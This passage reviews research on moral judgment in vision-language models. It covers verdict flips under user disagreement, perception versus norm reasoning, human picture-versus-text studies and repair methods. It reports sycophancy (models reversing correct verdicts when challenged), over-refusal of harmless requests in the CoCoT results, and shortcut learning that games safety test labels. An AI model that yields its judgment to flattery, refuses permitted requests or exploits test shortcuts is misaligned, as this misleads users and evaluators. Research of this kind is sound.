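Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, examined disagreement more closely. Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's opinion at the expense of accuracy. A model first saw a picture and chose "not morally wrong" or "morally wrong". It then got the same picture with its earlier answer and a message that disputed the answer without giving new evidence. The researchers used 1,264 Moralise photographs without captions and 600 generated pictures from Yan and colleagues' MM-MoralBench dataset. These are some of the flip rates, in percent.

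| Model | Moralise | MM-MoralBench |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 47.9 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 40.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Average of eight open models | 33.5 | 42.9 |
| Average of five proprietary models | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The published counts imply that disagreement lowered InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy on the Moralise photographs from 61 percent to 52 percent, only slightly better than guessing between the two possible answers. The model reversed 473 correct verdicts and 356 incorrect ones.

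GPT-4o was less stable than its flip rate suggests. Answers that chose neither option didn't count as flips, and their share on Moralise rose from 22 to 45 percent after the user disagreed. GPT-4o reversed only about 32 verdicts, but Rabby and colleagues list 264 photographs on which it was right at first but not afterwards. In most of these cases, it must have withdrawn a correct verdict without adopting the opposite one.

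Some flips had little to do with the individual picture. After the disagreement, Qwen2-VL-2B called 99.9 percent of the photographs morally wrong, regardless of its earlier answers. Rabby and colleagues found that models moved from approval to disapproval more often than the reverse, but they note that such near-constant answers partly explain this. Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA instead moved mainly towards approval.

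The results on MM-MoralBench are harder to interpret. Half of the 600 pictures were labeled "wrong" and half "not wrong", yet most models were right less than half the time, even where the second round improved their scores. The label depends on what the main character says, so a picture without those words may not justify either label. A model that changes its answer may then only be replacing one guess with another.

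The wording of the challenge also matters. Four models changed at most 1.5 percent of their verdicts on 130 Moralise photographs after a gentle suggestion, but between 6.2 and 40.9 percent on the full set after the stronger disagreement.

Flip rates from one experiment don't necessarily carry over to another. InternVL3.5-38B changed its verdict on 65.6 percent of Moralise photographs after a single disagreement in Rabby and colleagues' test, but on only 15 to 19 percent of items in each domain after up to five denials in Liu and colleagues' test. Qwen3-VL-2B did the opposite, flipping on 27.0 percent in the first test and 77 to 84 percent in the second. The tests differ in their wording and in whether the model also gets a text about the scene. Neither test includes a proprietary model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so we don't know how firmly the strongest models of late 2026 hold their verdicts.

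### Unstable verdicts and the case for blaming perception

When a user disagrees with a model's verdict, the photograph stays the same, and in models that encode the picture separately from the text, so do the image vectors that the language model receives. If the verdict in such a model then turns from right to wrong, the change came from how the model used the image or responded to the user, and a better encoder wouldn't directly prevent that.

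Perception may still play a part, because a model may give in more easily when its reading of the picture is uncertain. Qwen2-VL-7B flipped 6.0 percent of the time on 100 everyday photographs from COCO, compared with 23.1 percent on Moralise. Rabby and colleagues attribute the difference to the moral content of the Moralise pictures. But the everyday scenes may also be easier to judge, with no unclear action to interpret and little doubt about the verdict.

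Asking a factual question in each round would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a model first says that the man is driving and that reading is wrong, and a user then disagrees. If the model still says he is driving but now approves of reading, only its judgment has changed. If it now says the car is parked, the disagreement has changed its account of the scene too. An annotator who read only that second answer would probably label it a perception error, even though the model had correctly said at first that the man was driving.

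Instability also affects comparisons between a picture and a description. A model that changes its verdict after receiving a correct description may have missed the fact in the picture, or it may have responded to the extra text. In the persuasion results, invented backgrounds changed more than 40 percent of verdicts, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss. Researchers could check by giving the model an equally long but irrelevant description, such as one of the car's color and the weather. If that changed nearly as many verdicts as the sentence about the man driving, they couldn't attribute all the changes to perception failures.

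## Is there a clean line between seeing a situation and judging it?

Comparing a picture with a description assumes that someone can describe what is happening without judging it. This is nearly true for the man reading at the wheel, because "driving" implies no verdict on the driver. It is less true when one child is tormenting another, because the most natural word for what is happening, "bullying", also implies that it is wrong. Researchers can still separate seeing from judging in such cases, but only if they decide beforehand what counts as each.

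### Words that already judge

*Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* (McCurrie, Crone and colleagues, 2018) collects 69 short videos of wrongdoing for psychology experiments and summarizes each in a line, such as "A man steals a bike" or "A bigger boy bullies a smaller boy". These summaries work well as an index, but they would be poor ground-truth descriptions for a test of moral judgment, because a model could answer "wrong" from the word "steals" alone.

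Writing "takes" instead of "steals" removes the verdict but can also leave out evidence for it. Suppose the man has cut the lock and is looking over his shoulder. "A man takes a bike" omits both facts, and a reader might reasonably assume the bike is his.

Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying them seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate without describing much. Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or something speakers usually convey by using it. If speakers only convey it, a careful writer should be able to find a neutral substitute.

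John McDowell's disentangling argument casts doubt on such substitutes (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, entry on thick concepts). McDowell argued that people who don't grasp the evaluative point of a concept may be unable to tell which new cases it covers. Bullying can consist of a shove, a nickname or an empty seat at lunch, which have little in common physically. If McDowell is right, a model could have every neutral fact about a scene and still not recognize bullying, and it would be unclear whether the model had failed to read the situation or to judge it.

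### Details that matter only because of a norm

Even a writer who avoids thick words has to choose what to mention, and the choice depends on which norms the writer knows. A photograph might show a visitor crossing a living room in outdoor shoes. Someone from a country where guests take off their shoes at the door will probably mention the shoes. Someone else may write "a visitor walks across a living room", which is accurate but leaves out the only fact that matters to the moral judgment.

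People may make this selection without noticing. The philosophers Jonna Vance and Preston Werner argue that human attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant properties, as Hutton (2023) reports in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*. If they are right, someone who describes a photograph may unknowingly help a model by showing it which facts matter, as MSSBench's handwritten captions did.

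Seeing is also hard to separate from judging because viewers have to infer roles, intentions and relationships. In *Como ves, los fines no justifican los medios*, the Spanish translation of a 2012 article, Amit and Greene (2015) give the example of one person punching another in the face. An onlooker can see or easily infer that the harm is intentional and involves force, but can't tell from the punch alone whether the attacker wants revenge or is subduing a violent criminal. A description that states the motive therefore adds to what the picture shows, while one that omits it may leave out something that the rest of the picture makes fairly clear.

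### One picture, three descriptions

Suppose a photograph shows a taller boy holding a backpack above his head while a shorter boy reaches for it. The shorter boy has tears on his face, and two other children are laughing. People agree that the taller boy is wrong to hold up the backpack. Three hypothetical models label the action "okay", each for a different reason. Model A fails to detect the tears. Model B detects them but classifies the scene as a rough game. Model C correctly identifies that the taller boy is keeping the backpack from a child who is upset, but classifies teasing as harmless.

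A researcher could replace the photograph with any of these descriptions:

| Description | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A taller boy is holding a backpack above his head. A shorter boy with tears on his face is stretching an arm toward it. Two other children are laughing. |
| Incomplete | Two boys are standing in a schoolyard. One is holding a backpack in the air. Other children are laughing. |
| Verdict-laden | A boy is bullying a smaller boy by keeping his backpack from him. |

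As usual, the researcher blames perception if a model's answer changes to "wrong" and normative reasoning if it stays "okay". The likely results are:

| Model and its actual fault | Neutral | Incomplete | Verdict-laden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, misses the tears | "Wrong", blame perception | "Okay", blame reasoning | "Wrong", blame perception |
| B, takes the scene for a game | "Okay", blame reasoning | "Okay", blame reasoning | "Wrong", blame perception |
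| C, considers teasing harmless | "Okay", blame reasoning | "Okay", blame reasoning | "Wrong", blame perception |

The incomplete description makes all three models look bad at reasoning about norms, and the one that includes a verdict makes them look bad at seeing. A dataset with both kinds of description could produce a plausible average while attributing many individual errors to the wrong source.

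The neutral description correctly singles out model A, but it doesn't distinguish B from C. Model B gets all the visible facts right but fails to identify what is going on. Its mistake could be classified as either perception or reasoning, and published error counts are hard to compare because they depend on the same choice.

Even the neutral description contains some interpretation. "Stretching an arm toward it" suggests that the boy wants the backpack. A writer could describe only the positions of arms and bodies, but then the model would have to reconstruct the scene from something like a diagram, which it doesn't have to do with the photograph.

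### Can wrongness itself be visible?

Some philosophers think the line between seeing and judging is blurred because people can perceive moral properties. In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) distinguishes perceiving that something is wrong from merely perceiving something that is wrong. A dog can see a brutal stabbing, but it presumably doesn't see that the stabbing is wrong. Audi holds that people can see this, and that such perception can give them moral knowledge. The strongest version of the view is contentful moral perception, which Werner (2023), in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, defines as the thesis that moral properties can be perceived in the same sense as "tables, tigers, and tomatoes".

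The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* gives uniformity as one reason to think people can perceive right and wrong. If people learn about most of the world through experience, it would be tidy if they learned about right and wrong in the same way. One objection is that moral properties don't seem to cause experiences as tomatoes do. Another is that wrongness has no characteristic look, since a theft and a broken promise can both be wrong without looking alike.

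Alternatively, people may see ordinary facts and then infer the moral verdict, often so fast that it feels like seeing. Physicists similarly say they see a proton in a cloud chamber, when they actually see a trail of vapor. Crow (2014) considers someone who comes across a group of people torturing a cat and can "just 'see'" that it is wrong. Crow argues that theories of literal moral perception, at least those that treat moral facts as separate from and additional to natural facts, covertly rely on moral knowledge that doesn't come from experience.

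Thick properties such as cruelty are easier to imagine seeing than wrongness. But Faraci (2014), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, points out that seeing such properties would make moral knowledge purely perceptual only if knowing that something is wrong is based on knowing that it is, for example, cruel, which Faraci doubts.

In experiments on models, this dispute affects how researchers describe the results more than the results themselves. If a model correctly identifies the tears and the boy's wish to get his backpack back but still rates the act acceptable, researchers who follow Audi could say that it failed to perceive the wrongness, whereas on Crow's view it lacks moral knowledge that no picture could supply. Either way, more facts about the scene won't correct the verdict. Audi's example of the dog also shows that someone who believes in moral perception can still distinguish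 seeing a deed from seeing that it is wrong, which is the only distinction the experiments need.

### People also judge pictures and text differently

A model that changes its verdict when a description replaces a picture may be responding to format as people do. Some evidence suggests that format affects people's judgments, but little of it comes from photographs of everyday behavior.

Amit and Greene studied mental images in three experiments in which everyone read text, mostly about killing one person to save several. In one experiment, 51 people took matching memory tests with shapes and with words. Those who did better with shapes relative to words found the killing less acceptable (r = −0.37). In another, with 43 people, a memory task with shapes made participants more accepting of the killing than an equally difficult task with words did (partial η² = 0.16, a fairly large effect).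 Remembering the shapes presumably made it harder to picture the scene.

The remaining experiment, with 342 people who reported picturing the dilemma they read, tested why images might have this effect. Those who read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley pictured him more vividly than the five people his death would save (d = 0.6). Those who read about diverting the trolley toward one person showed no clear difference. These mental images explained only part of the greater opposition to pushing than to diverting, and the statistical evidence for that part is weak (z = 2.04).

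There appears to be no published direct replication. *The perspective-simulating mind* (2026) also asked people to report their mental images of these dilemmas and found no robust difference in vividness between the dilemmas. It measured overall vividness, not which person people pictured more clearly, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding. In the footbridge dilemma, people who pictured the scene as an onlooker found pushing more acceptable than those who pictured it through their own eyes.

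Virtual reality seems to have the opposite effect. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including four studies that compared virtual reality with text on dilemmas of this kind. In all four, more people chose the sacrifice in virtual reality than in text (95 vs. 76 percent, 82 vs. 77, 43 vs. 31 and 36 vs. 18). The samples ranged from 40 to 107 people, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

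Many other studies in the review compare what people do in virtual reality with what they call acceptable in a survey, which changes the question along with the format. In *Virtual Morality*, 63.3 percent pushed the man in virtual reality, but only 10 percent of those who read the dilemma found pushing acceptable. The same 10 percent said they would push him, so the difference between judging an act and choosing it doesn't fully explain the gap. Saying what one would do also differs from doing it. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, some participants attributed their choice in virtual reality to error or impulse, while nobody who answered on paper did.

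*Virtual Morality* suggests that virtual reality makes people more aware of the bad outcome of doing nothing, whereas Amit and Greene's readers mainly pictured the person to be sacrificed. If both accounts are right, an image's effect on moral judgment depends heavily on what it emphasizes.

The closest study to the driving case is *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), which had 457 professional ethicists judge ordinary traffic scenes, half from text and half from computer-generated video. In one scene, a parent is driving a child to school. The parent is either caring or abusive, stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and then arrives safely or has a minor collision. Participants rated how acceptable the driver's behavior was from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each feature changed the rating, with the effect size in standard deviations (d) in brackets.

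| Comparison | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character minus bad character | +1.06 (0.50) | +3.72 (1.88) |
| Rule kept minus rule broken | −1.37 (0.69) | +1.66 (0.84) |
| No collision minus collision | +1.97 (0.99) | +0.13 (0.07) |

People who watched the video preferred drivers who followed the rules, while people who read the text preferred those who broke them. The collision affected readers' ratings but had no detectable effect on viewers' ratings. The published averages imply overall ratings of about 4.5 for text and 4.1 for video, and comparing only those would have missed almost all of these differences.

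Some of these differences may not replicate. An earlier study with the same texts and similar participants didn't find the preference for breaking rules, and Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for it. They also excluded 339 of the 796 people they recruited, mostly for incomplete or uniform answers. The videos opened with striking scenes of cruelty or neglect when the driver was a bad character, which may have drawn attention away from the collision. In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen, and the collision did affect their judgments (d = 0.26 to 0.29).

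*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) found much less difference between formats. In two studies with 85 and 93 participants, people chose which of two obstacles a car should spare, using either realistic scenes or text with simple visual markers. Across conditions, they spared children in about 90 percent of cases and elderly people in about 10 percent. Realistic scenes clearly made people value the elderly more in the second study, but not in the first. The deciding facts were the potential victims' age and sex, which words convey about as well as pictures. Format may matter more when people have to form an impression of someone's character, as in Cecchini and colleagues' study.

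These findings make models harder to score. If the correct answers come from people who saw a photograph, a model that judged written descriptions exactly as people do would still lose points wherever people who read the description disagree with people who saw the photograph.

Treating the text version as the standard is also risky. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* treats the gap between models' responses to text and to images as an alignment problem, but some of that gap might resemble the one in people's responses. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when given text or captions but almost never when given an image, and the human studies don't justify that difference.

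### Fixing the description in advance

A blurred line can still be useful if everyone knows where the researchers drew it. They could sort the facts about each picture into layers before testing any model. For the backpack photograph, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Visible facts | The raised backpack, the outstretched arm, the tears, the laughing children |
| Situation reading | The shorter boy wants the backpack back, and he isn't enjoying a game |
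| Verdict | Holding up the backpack is wrong here |

A model would judge the action from the picture, then from the visible facts, then from the visible facts and the situation reading together. If F and S are its accuracy with these two descriptions, V its accuracy with the picture and H the human score, the usual decomposition gains a third part:

H − V = (F − V) + (S − F) + (H − S)

The middle part is the loss from misreading situations. In the example, the visible facts would correct model A, the situation reading would correct model B, and neither would correct model C, so the three faults now produce different patterns of answers.

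To make this work, the researchers would need written rules that ban words such as "steals", "bullies" and "rude" from both descriptions and state where to put borderline facts, such as who owns the backpack. To make the descriptions complete, people who know the relevant norms could list the facts that would count for or against the action. Other people, who don't know the expected verdict, could then look for those facts in the picture and record whether each is present, absent or impossible to determine. A third group could read the finished descriptions and guess whether the writer approved of the behavior. If their guesses were right much more often than the bare facts would explain, the wording would need revision.

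Situation reading also needs its own questions and answer key. An evaluator could ask a model whether the shorter boy is playing, is upset or could be either before asking for a verdict. People would answer the same questions, and items they disagree on would go into a separate group instead of counting as errors. McCurrie and colleagues similarly had viewers rate how wrong the behavior in each video was, describe it in one sentence and rate how clear the events were. Clarity and wrongness were only weakly correlated (r = 0.18), which suggests that viewers can treat them as separate questions. The correlation might be stronger in a more varied collection, since the researchers kept only videos that most people considered wrong.

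Finally, a separate group of people would have to judge the items in each format, with every group answering the same question. The question has to stay the same because the way researchers ask can reverse which of two actions people consider morally better, as *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 participants. Researchers could then check whether a model's verdicts change between formats on the same items as people's do, and by about as much.

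## Which repairs work, and what do they reveal about the cause?

Several repairs raise models' scores on questions about norms, but few show what was wrong. Training on examples of acceptable and unacceptable actions helped every model that Han and colleagues retrained, and showing GPT-4o similar situations from *EgoNormia* helped it answer new questions. In both cases, the model may have learned something besides norms, such as when to use an unusual answer or how to read the scene.

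A repair is informative about the cause of an error if it changes only one thing. If supplying norms alone raises a model's accuracy, the model probably lacked those norms or wasn't applying them. But most repairs also make the prompt longer, show the model what good answers look like or make it more cautious, so the control condition matters as much as the gain.

### Ninety thousand machine-written examples

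Han and colleagues had ChatGPT write three actions, with explanations, for each of 30,000 image descriptions: one that would be wrong in the scene, one that would be okay and one unrelated to it. They used these 90,000 examples to retrain three language models that judged from captions and two models that received the picture itself. The caption-based models got the same BLIP-2 captions as before, so better captions can't explain their gains. The table shows scores on the high-agreement situations before and after training, in percent.

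| Model | Wrong | Okay | Impossible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, captions | 18.7 → 35.3 | 99.1 → 64.0 | 8.3 → 67.5 | 42.1 → 55.6 |
| GPT-3 Curie, captions | 28.3 → 29.4 | 52.3 → 76.3 | 28.5 → 63.0 | 36.4 → 56.2 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, captions | 12.3 → 31.0 | 97.4 → 69.7 | 0.0 → 73.3 | 36.6 → 58.0 |
| LLaVA, picture | 3.2 → 34.8 | 98.6 → 92.3 | 1.0 → 21.9 | 34.3 → 49.7 |
| InstructBLIP (Flan), picture | 24.6 → 46.5 | 98.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 3.3 | 41.9 → 47.9 |

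Davinci's average rose by 21.4 points after training. Gains on "impossible" added 24.4 points and gains on "wrong" added 6.2, but losses on "okay" took away 9.2. Before training, Davinci never correctly answered "impossible", so much of the gain came from starting to use that label. On "wrong" and "okay" alone, its average fell from 54.9 to 50.4, and Vicuna's fell from 58.9 to 49.7.

In 322 of the divided situations, the judges split between "wrong" and "okay", and a model gets credit for either answer. The only valid answer that counts as an error is "impossible". After training, Vicuna's score on these situations fell from 98.8 to 40.1 percent and Davinci's from 100 to 55 percent. The models apparently called about half of these actions impossible, although none of the judges did.

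Han and colleagues interpret the lower "okay" scores as the models becoming more conservative. But on the 376 situations where judges were split between "okay" and "impossible", Vicuna and Davinci answered "wrong", the only answer counted as an error, less than 3 percent of the time. They had become much more likely to call an action impossible, but there was little sign that they called acceptable actions wrong.

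The training examples probably caused this. The actions used as examples of "impossible" were only unrelated to the scene, such as going hiking with friends when the picture shows people posing with a cake. In NormLens, ChatGPT wrote each action for a different scene, so many actions are unrelated to the photograph even when they are possible. Reading a book is unrelated to driving, for example, so a model that has learned to match actions to scenes may label it impossible when it should label it wrong.

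The two models that saw the picture answered "impossible" much less often, so their other scores are easier to interpret. Both recognized far more of the wrong situations and were only slightly less accurate on the okay ones. But a model can also get this result by answering "wrong" on less evidence. Signal detection theory separates this change of cutoff from a better ability to tell the two kinds of situation apart, which it measures as d′, the distance between the two kinds in standard deviations.

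If we treat errors on these two labels as confusions between "wrong" and "okay", InstructBLIP's d′ was about 1.5 both before and after training, so a lower cutoff could explain its whole gain. LLaVA's d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.0, so it seems to have become better at telling wrong actions from acceptable ones, though the 0.3 is a rough estimate because the model had rejected "okay" in only about a dozen of these situations.

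Even LLaVA's gain doesn't establish that it had lacked norm knowledge. It trained with pictures, so it may also have learned to extract more information from them, and the training may have undone damage from its earlier training on image instructions. A useful control would be to retrain the models on the same examples with the "wrong" and "okay" labels shuffled. This would teach them the answer format and the use of "impossible" without teaching them norms. Any further gain from the correct labels would then be better evidence that norms were missing.

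### Showing the model similar situations

Rezaei and colleagues concluded from their error analysis that models read scenes well but fail to find and apply the right norms. They therefore built NormThinker, which leaves the model unchanged. The model first extracts the context of a clip. NormThinker then searches *EgoNormia* for similar contexts and adds the five best matches to the prompt as examples of accepted behavior. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o on questions held out from the search and ran a control with randomly chosen examples.

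| Examples in the prompt | Action and justification | Action | Justification | Sensible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 59.6 |
| Random | 41.3 | 51.0 | 45.7 | 52.6 |
| Five best matches | 49.2 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 56.2 |

On the main score, random examples, used as a control, added 1.5 points, while the best-matching examples added 9.4. The control therefore rules out a longer prompt, familiarity with the format and general hints about the answer key (for example, that "none of the above" is rarely correct) as explanations for most of the gain.

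The separate scores for action and justification are less clear. Random examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the action by 6.1 points, and the best matches raised it by another 3.5. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from random examples. Similarity to the scene mattered mainly for choosing the justification.

GPT-4o's score for marking every sensible action fell with both kinds of examples. Rezaei and colleagues had found that the models' most common error was choosing actions that weren't sensible, and they designed NormThinker partly to correct this. If the examples had taught GPT-4o what is appropriate in a setting, this score should have risen too. Examples with one accepted action each may instead have led it to mark too few actions.

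The random control also can't show whether the best matches supplied norms or helped GPT-4o read the scene. An example about people moving furniture could help it recognize that the people in a new clip are lifting a couch. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing GPT-4o the best matches without their accepted actions. If the score stayed near 49, most of the gain would come from the similar situations, whereas if it fell back towards 41, more of it would come from the accepted actions.

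Those actions could help for a reason that has little to do with good judgment. Li and colleagues reviewed *EgoNormia*'s labels and found that the problems were mostly in how the labels framed the scene and what they prioritized. The labels on a clip's closest matches may share the priorities of its own label, so GPT-4o could score higher by copying those priorities even where reviewers would reject them.

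Models did much better on SNIC, a test by Abrams and colleagues, when they were given a list of norms. Because the test is text-only, better scene reading can't explain the gain. The result is stronger evidence that models can fail because they lack the right norm, although the list also hinted at how the answers would be scored.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried NormThinker on videos from a robot's point of view. GPT-4o got 1 of 11 questions right without examples and 5 of 11 with them, while people got 8. Even if the examples corrected four answers without making any right answer wrong, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

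### Describing the scene before judging it

Some repairs try to improve perception by making the model describe the picture before it answers. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, tested a prompt with three stages: describe what is visible, work out what is going on, then apply social conventions. Its stages resemble the steps from pixels to verdict, and the researchers also tested shorter versions. (Several of the same people later built MM-SCALE.)

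Most of their tasks ask what someone means or thinks, not whether an action is acceptable. In VAGUE, the model has to interpret an ambiguous remark about a picture. For example, someone asks a person who is drinking whether they plan to set a record for not speaking, and the model has to work out that the speaker wants them to talk. MoMentS asks what people in video frames believe, feel or intend. These are GPT-4o's scores, in percent:

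| Prompt | VAGUE | MoMentS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 61.6 | 70.7 |
| Reason step by step | 60.0 | 68.1 |
| List objects and their relations first | 50.1 | 70.8 |
| Describe | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| Describe and interpret | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| Describe, interpret and apply conventions | 67.4 | 72.3 |

A description alone added 1.9 points on VAGUE, about a third of the full prompt's gain, and lowered the score on MoMentS. MoMentS has only 325 questions, so the differences from a direct answer amount to at most 14 answers. On VAGUE, a formal list of objects and relations lowered GPT-4o's score by 11.5 points. More detail about a scene can evidently reduce accuracy when the question requires different detail.

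Park and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to check GPT-4o's descriptions for VAGUE. It judged that the picture supported 91.9 percent of the claims, excluding those it was unsure about. Each description made about seven claims, so if errors were independent, only about 57 percent of the descriptions would be free of them. Asking for a description makes a model state what it sees but doesn't correct its perceptual errors.

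The full prompt also helped some newer models. Gemini 3 Flash gained 4.4 points on VAGUE and 6.5 on MoMentS, while GPT-5.2 gained 2.8 on VAGUE and lost 0.4 on MoMentS. In the last stage, the model is asked to use social conventions to choose the most plausible answer, so even the full prompt doesn't test whether a model knows what is acceptable.

Another test is closer to judging norms, since it uses requests that a model should sometimes refuse. Park and colleagues removed stages from the prompt and counted both kinds of error that GPT-4o made.

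| Stages in the prompt | Harmful requests it didn't refuse (%) | Harmless requests it refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm only | 19.2 | 14.9 |
| Description and norm | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Situation and norm | 15.6 | 24.4 |
| All three | 14.9 | 22.4 |

Park and colleagues consider the full prompt the best balance. But if the two errors count equally, the norm stage alone does best, with an average error of 17.1 percent compared with 18.7 percent for the full prompt. When a description came before the norm stage, GPT-4o refused more requests of both kinds, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. The harmful requests in this test came with safe pictures, so a model could recognize them from the text alone.

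### Captions, intentions and caution

A more elaborate repair produced much larger gains. *SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) had small open models caption a picture, infer the user's intent and then respond. It tested the method on SIUO, where an innocent picture and an innocent question can together call for a careful answer. In one example, the picture shows a painting in a gallery, and the user asks which brush to use to add to it. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o-mini judged safe.

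| Input besides the question | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Mistral Small 3.2 | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 19.3 | 31.1 | 28.1 |
| Picture and own caption | 36.5 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| Picture, caption and inferred intent | 51.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Caption and inferred intent, no picture | 46.7 | 58.4 | 64.1 |

The captions added 10 to 20 points. Each model wrote its own caption and so got no outside information about the scene, which may mean that the models had seen the important details but failed to use them. The gain could also come from the instruction that Na and colleagues describe for responding with a caption, because it asks for a safe, responsible answer without risky or illegal content. Testing that request with the picture alone would show how much it raises the scores by itself.

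The inferred intentions added another 14 to 15 points. They came from a prompt with five worked examples, three of which suggest a worrying motive for an ordinary question. In one, a person asks what is written on the signs on the left at a political rally, and the example suggests they may want to incite targeted criticism. Such examples may help a model detect risks, but they may also just lead it to assume bad motives. LLaVA's effectiveness score fell from 92.2 to 77.8, meaning its responses became less useful overall. The other two models' scores stayed about the same or rose, so caution doesn't seem to have made their answers less useful.

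MSSBench is better suited to detecting caution, because half of its cases are safe. On this benchmark, the models' own captions brought small gains at most. *Multimodal Situational Safety*, the paper that introduced MSSBench, also tested dividing the work among several agents, each with its own subtask. It attributes the remaining errors to both imperfect visual understanding and imperfect safety judgment.

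Once the models had a caption and an inferred intention, the picture made little difference. Removing the picture lowered LLaVA's score by 4.8 points and raised the other two models' scores by 2 to 3. The caption evidently contained most of what these models could use, but a better model might get more from the picture.

### Reasoning longer about the same evidence

Step-by-step prompting gives a model no new facts or norms. If it reliably raised accuracy, that would suggest the model already had what it needed and had failed to use it. But on MM-SCALE, it raised accuracy in ordering actions for the same picture in only two of the six models that Park and colleagues tested, and most changes in either direction were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

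It did lead models to give the same few ratings more often. A control that matched this narrower spread had almost exactly the same effect on calibration (how well each rating matched the average human rating). Park and colleagues infer that the change came from the spread of ratings and not from better ordering.

Giving LLaVA-OneVision three worked examples had a similar effect. Its average distance from the human rating fell from 1.48 to 1.16 points, but its accuracy in ordering actions rose only from 0.552 to 0.566. It apparently learned more about how people use the scale than about which actions they prefer, much as Davinci learned to use "impossible" from training.

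Longer reasoning also did little to make explanations depend on the picture. Park and colleagues tested five models on 500 actions, comparing longer reasoning with a request for a direct justification. Longer reasoning reduced the share of explanations that did not rely on the picture when people's explanations did, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points in each model.

These results cover ordinary step-by-step prompting, and Park and colleagues note that a prompt designed for comparing actions might work better. They leave for future work any training that ties a verdict to visual evidence, and there appears to be no published test of such training on moral judgments. One could adapt the method that teaches models to decline when the proper image is missing. A model would learn to judge reading a book as "wrong" with the driving picture, "okay" with the sofa picture and "cannot tell" with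 a blank image.

### What retraining can teach by accident

Researchers have also trained models on written reasoning about pictures. In *CoCoT*, Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the correct answers and had it write three-stage explanations leading to them. After training on these explanations, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 43.1 percent on new VAGUE questions, up from 38.5, with no mention of the stages in the prompt. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had internalized the stages. But they compared the trained model only with the untrained one, and training on the answers alone might have raised the score as much.

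*SafeSceneReason* (2026) includes that comparison for questions about workplace hazards. Training improved Qwen3.5-9B substantially, and the gains were larger and more consistent when the model was trained on step-by-step reasoning rather than answers alone. The reasoning must therefore have taught the model something that the answers didn't, but it isn't clear whether this was mainly how to find hazards in a picture or what makes them dangerous, because the training data combine workplace images with knowledge from accident investigations.

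Retraining can also teach a model to exploit flaws in a test. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examines five public tests in which safety is supposed to depend on both the picture and the request. In each test, a simple classifier could predict many of the labels from the picture alone or the request alone. On pairs of requests about the same picture, a classifier without the picture reached an AUROC of 0.9645, meaning it ranked a random unsafe request above a random safe one about 96 percent of the time.

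A model trained on such data could become much more accurate without getting better at reading scenes or applying norms to them. Researchers can check for this by testing the model without the pictures, both before and after training. If its accuracy improves as much without the pictures as with them, it has probably learned which requests tend to have which label.
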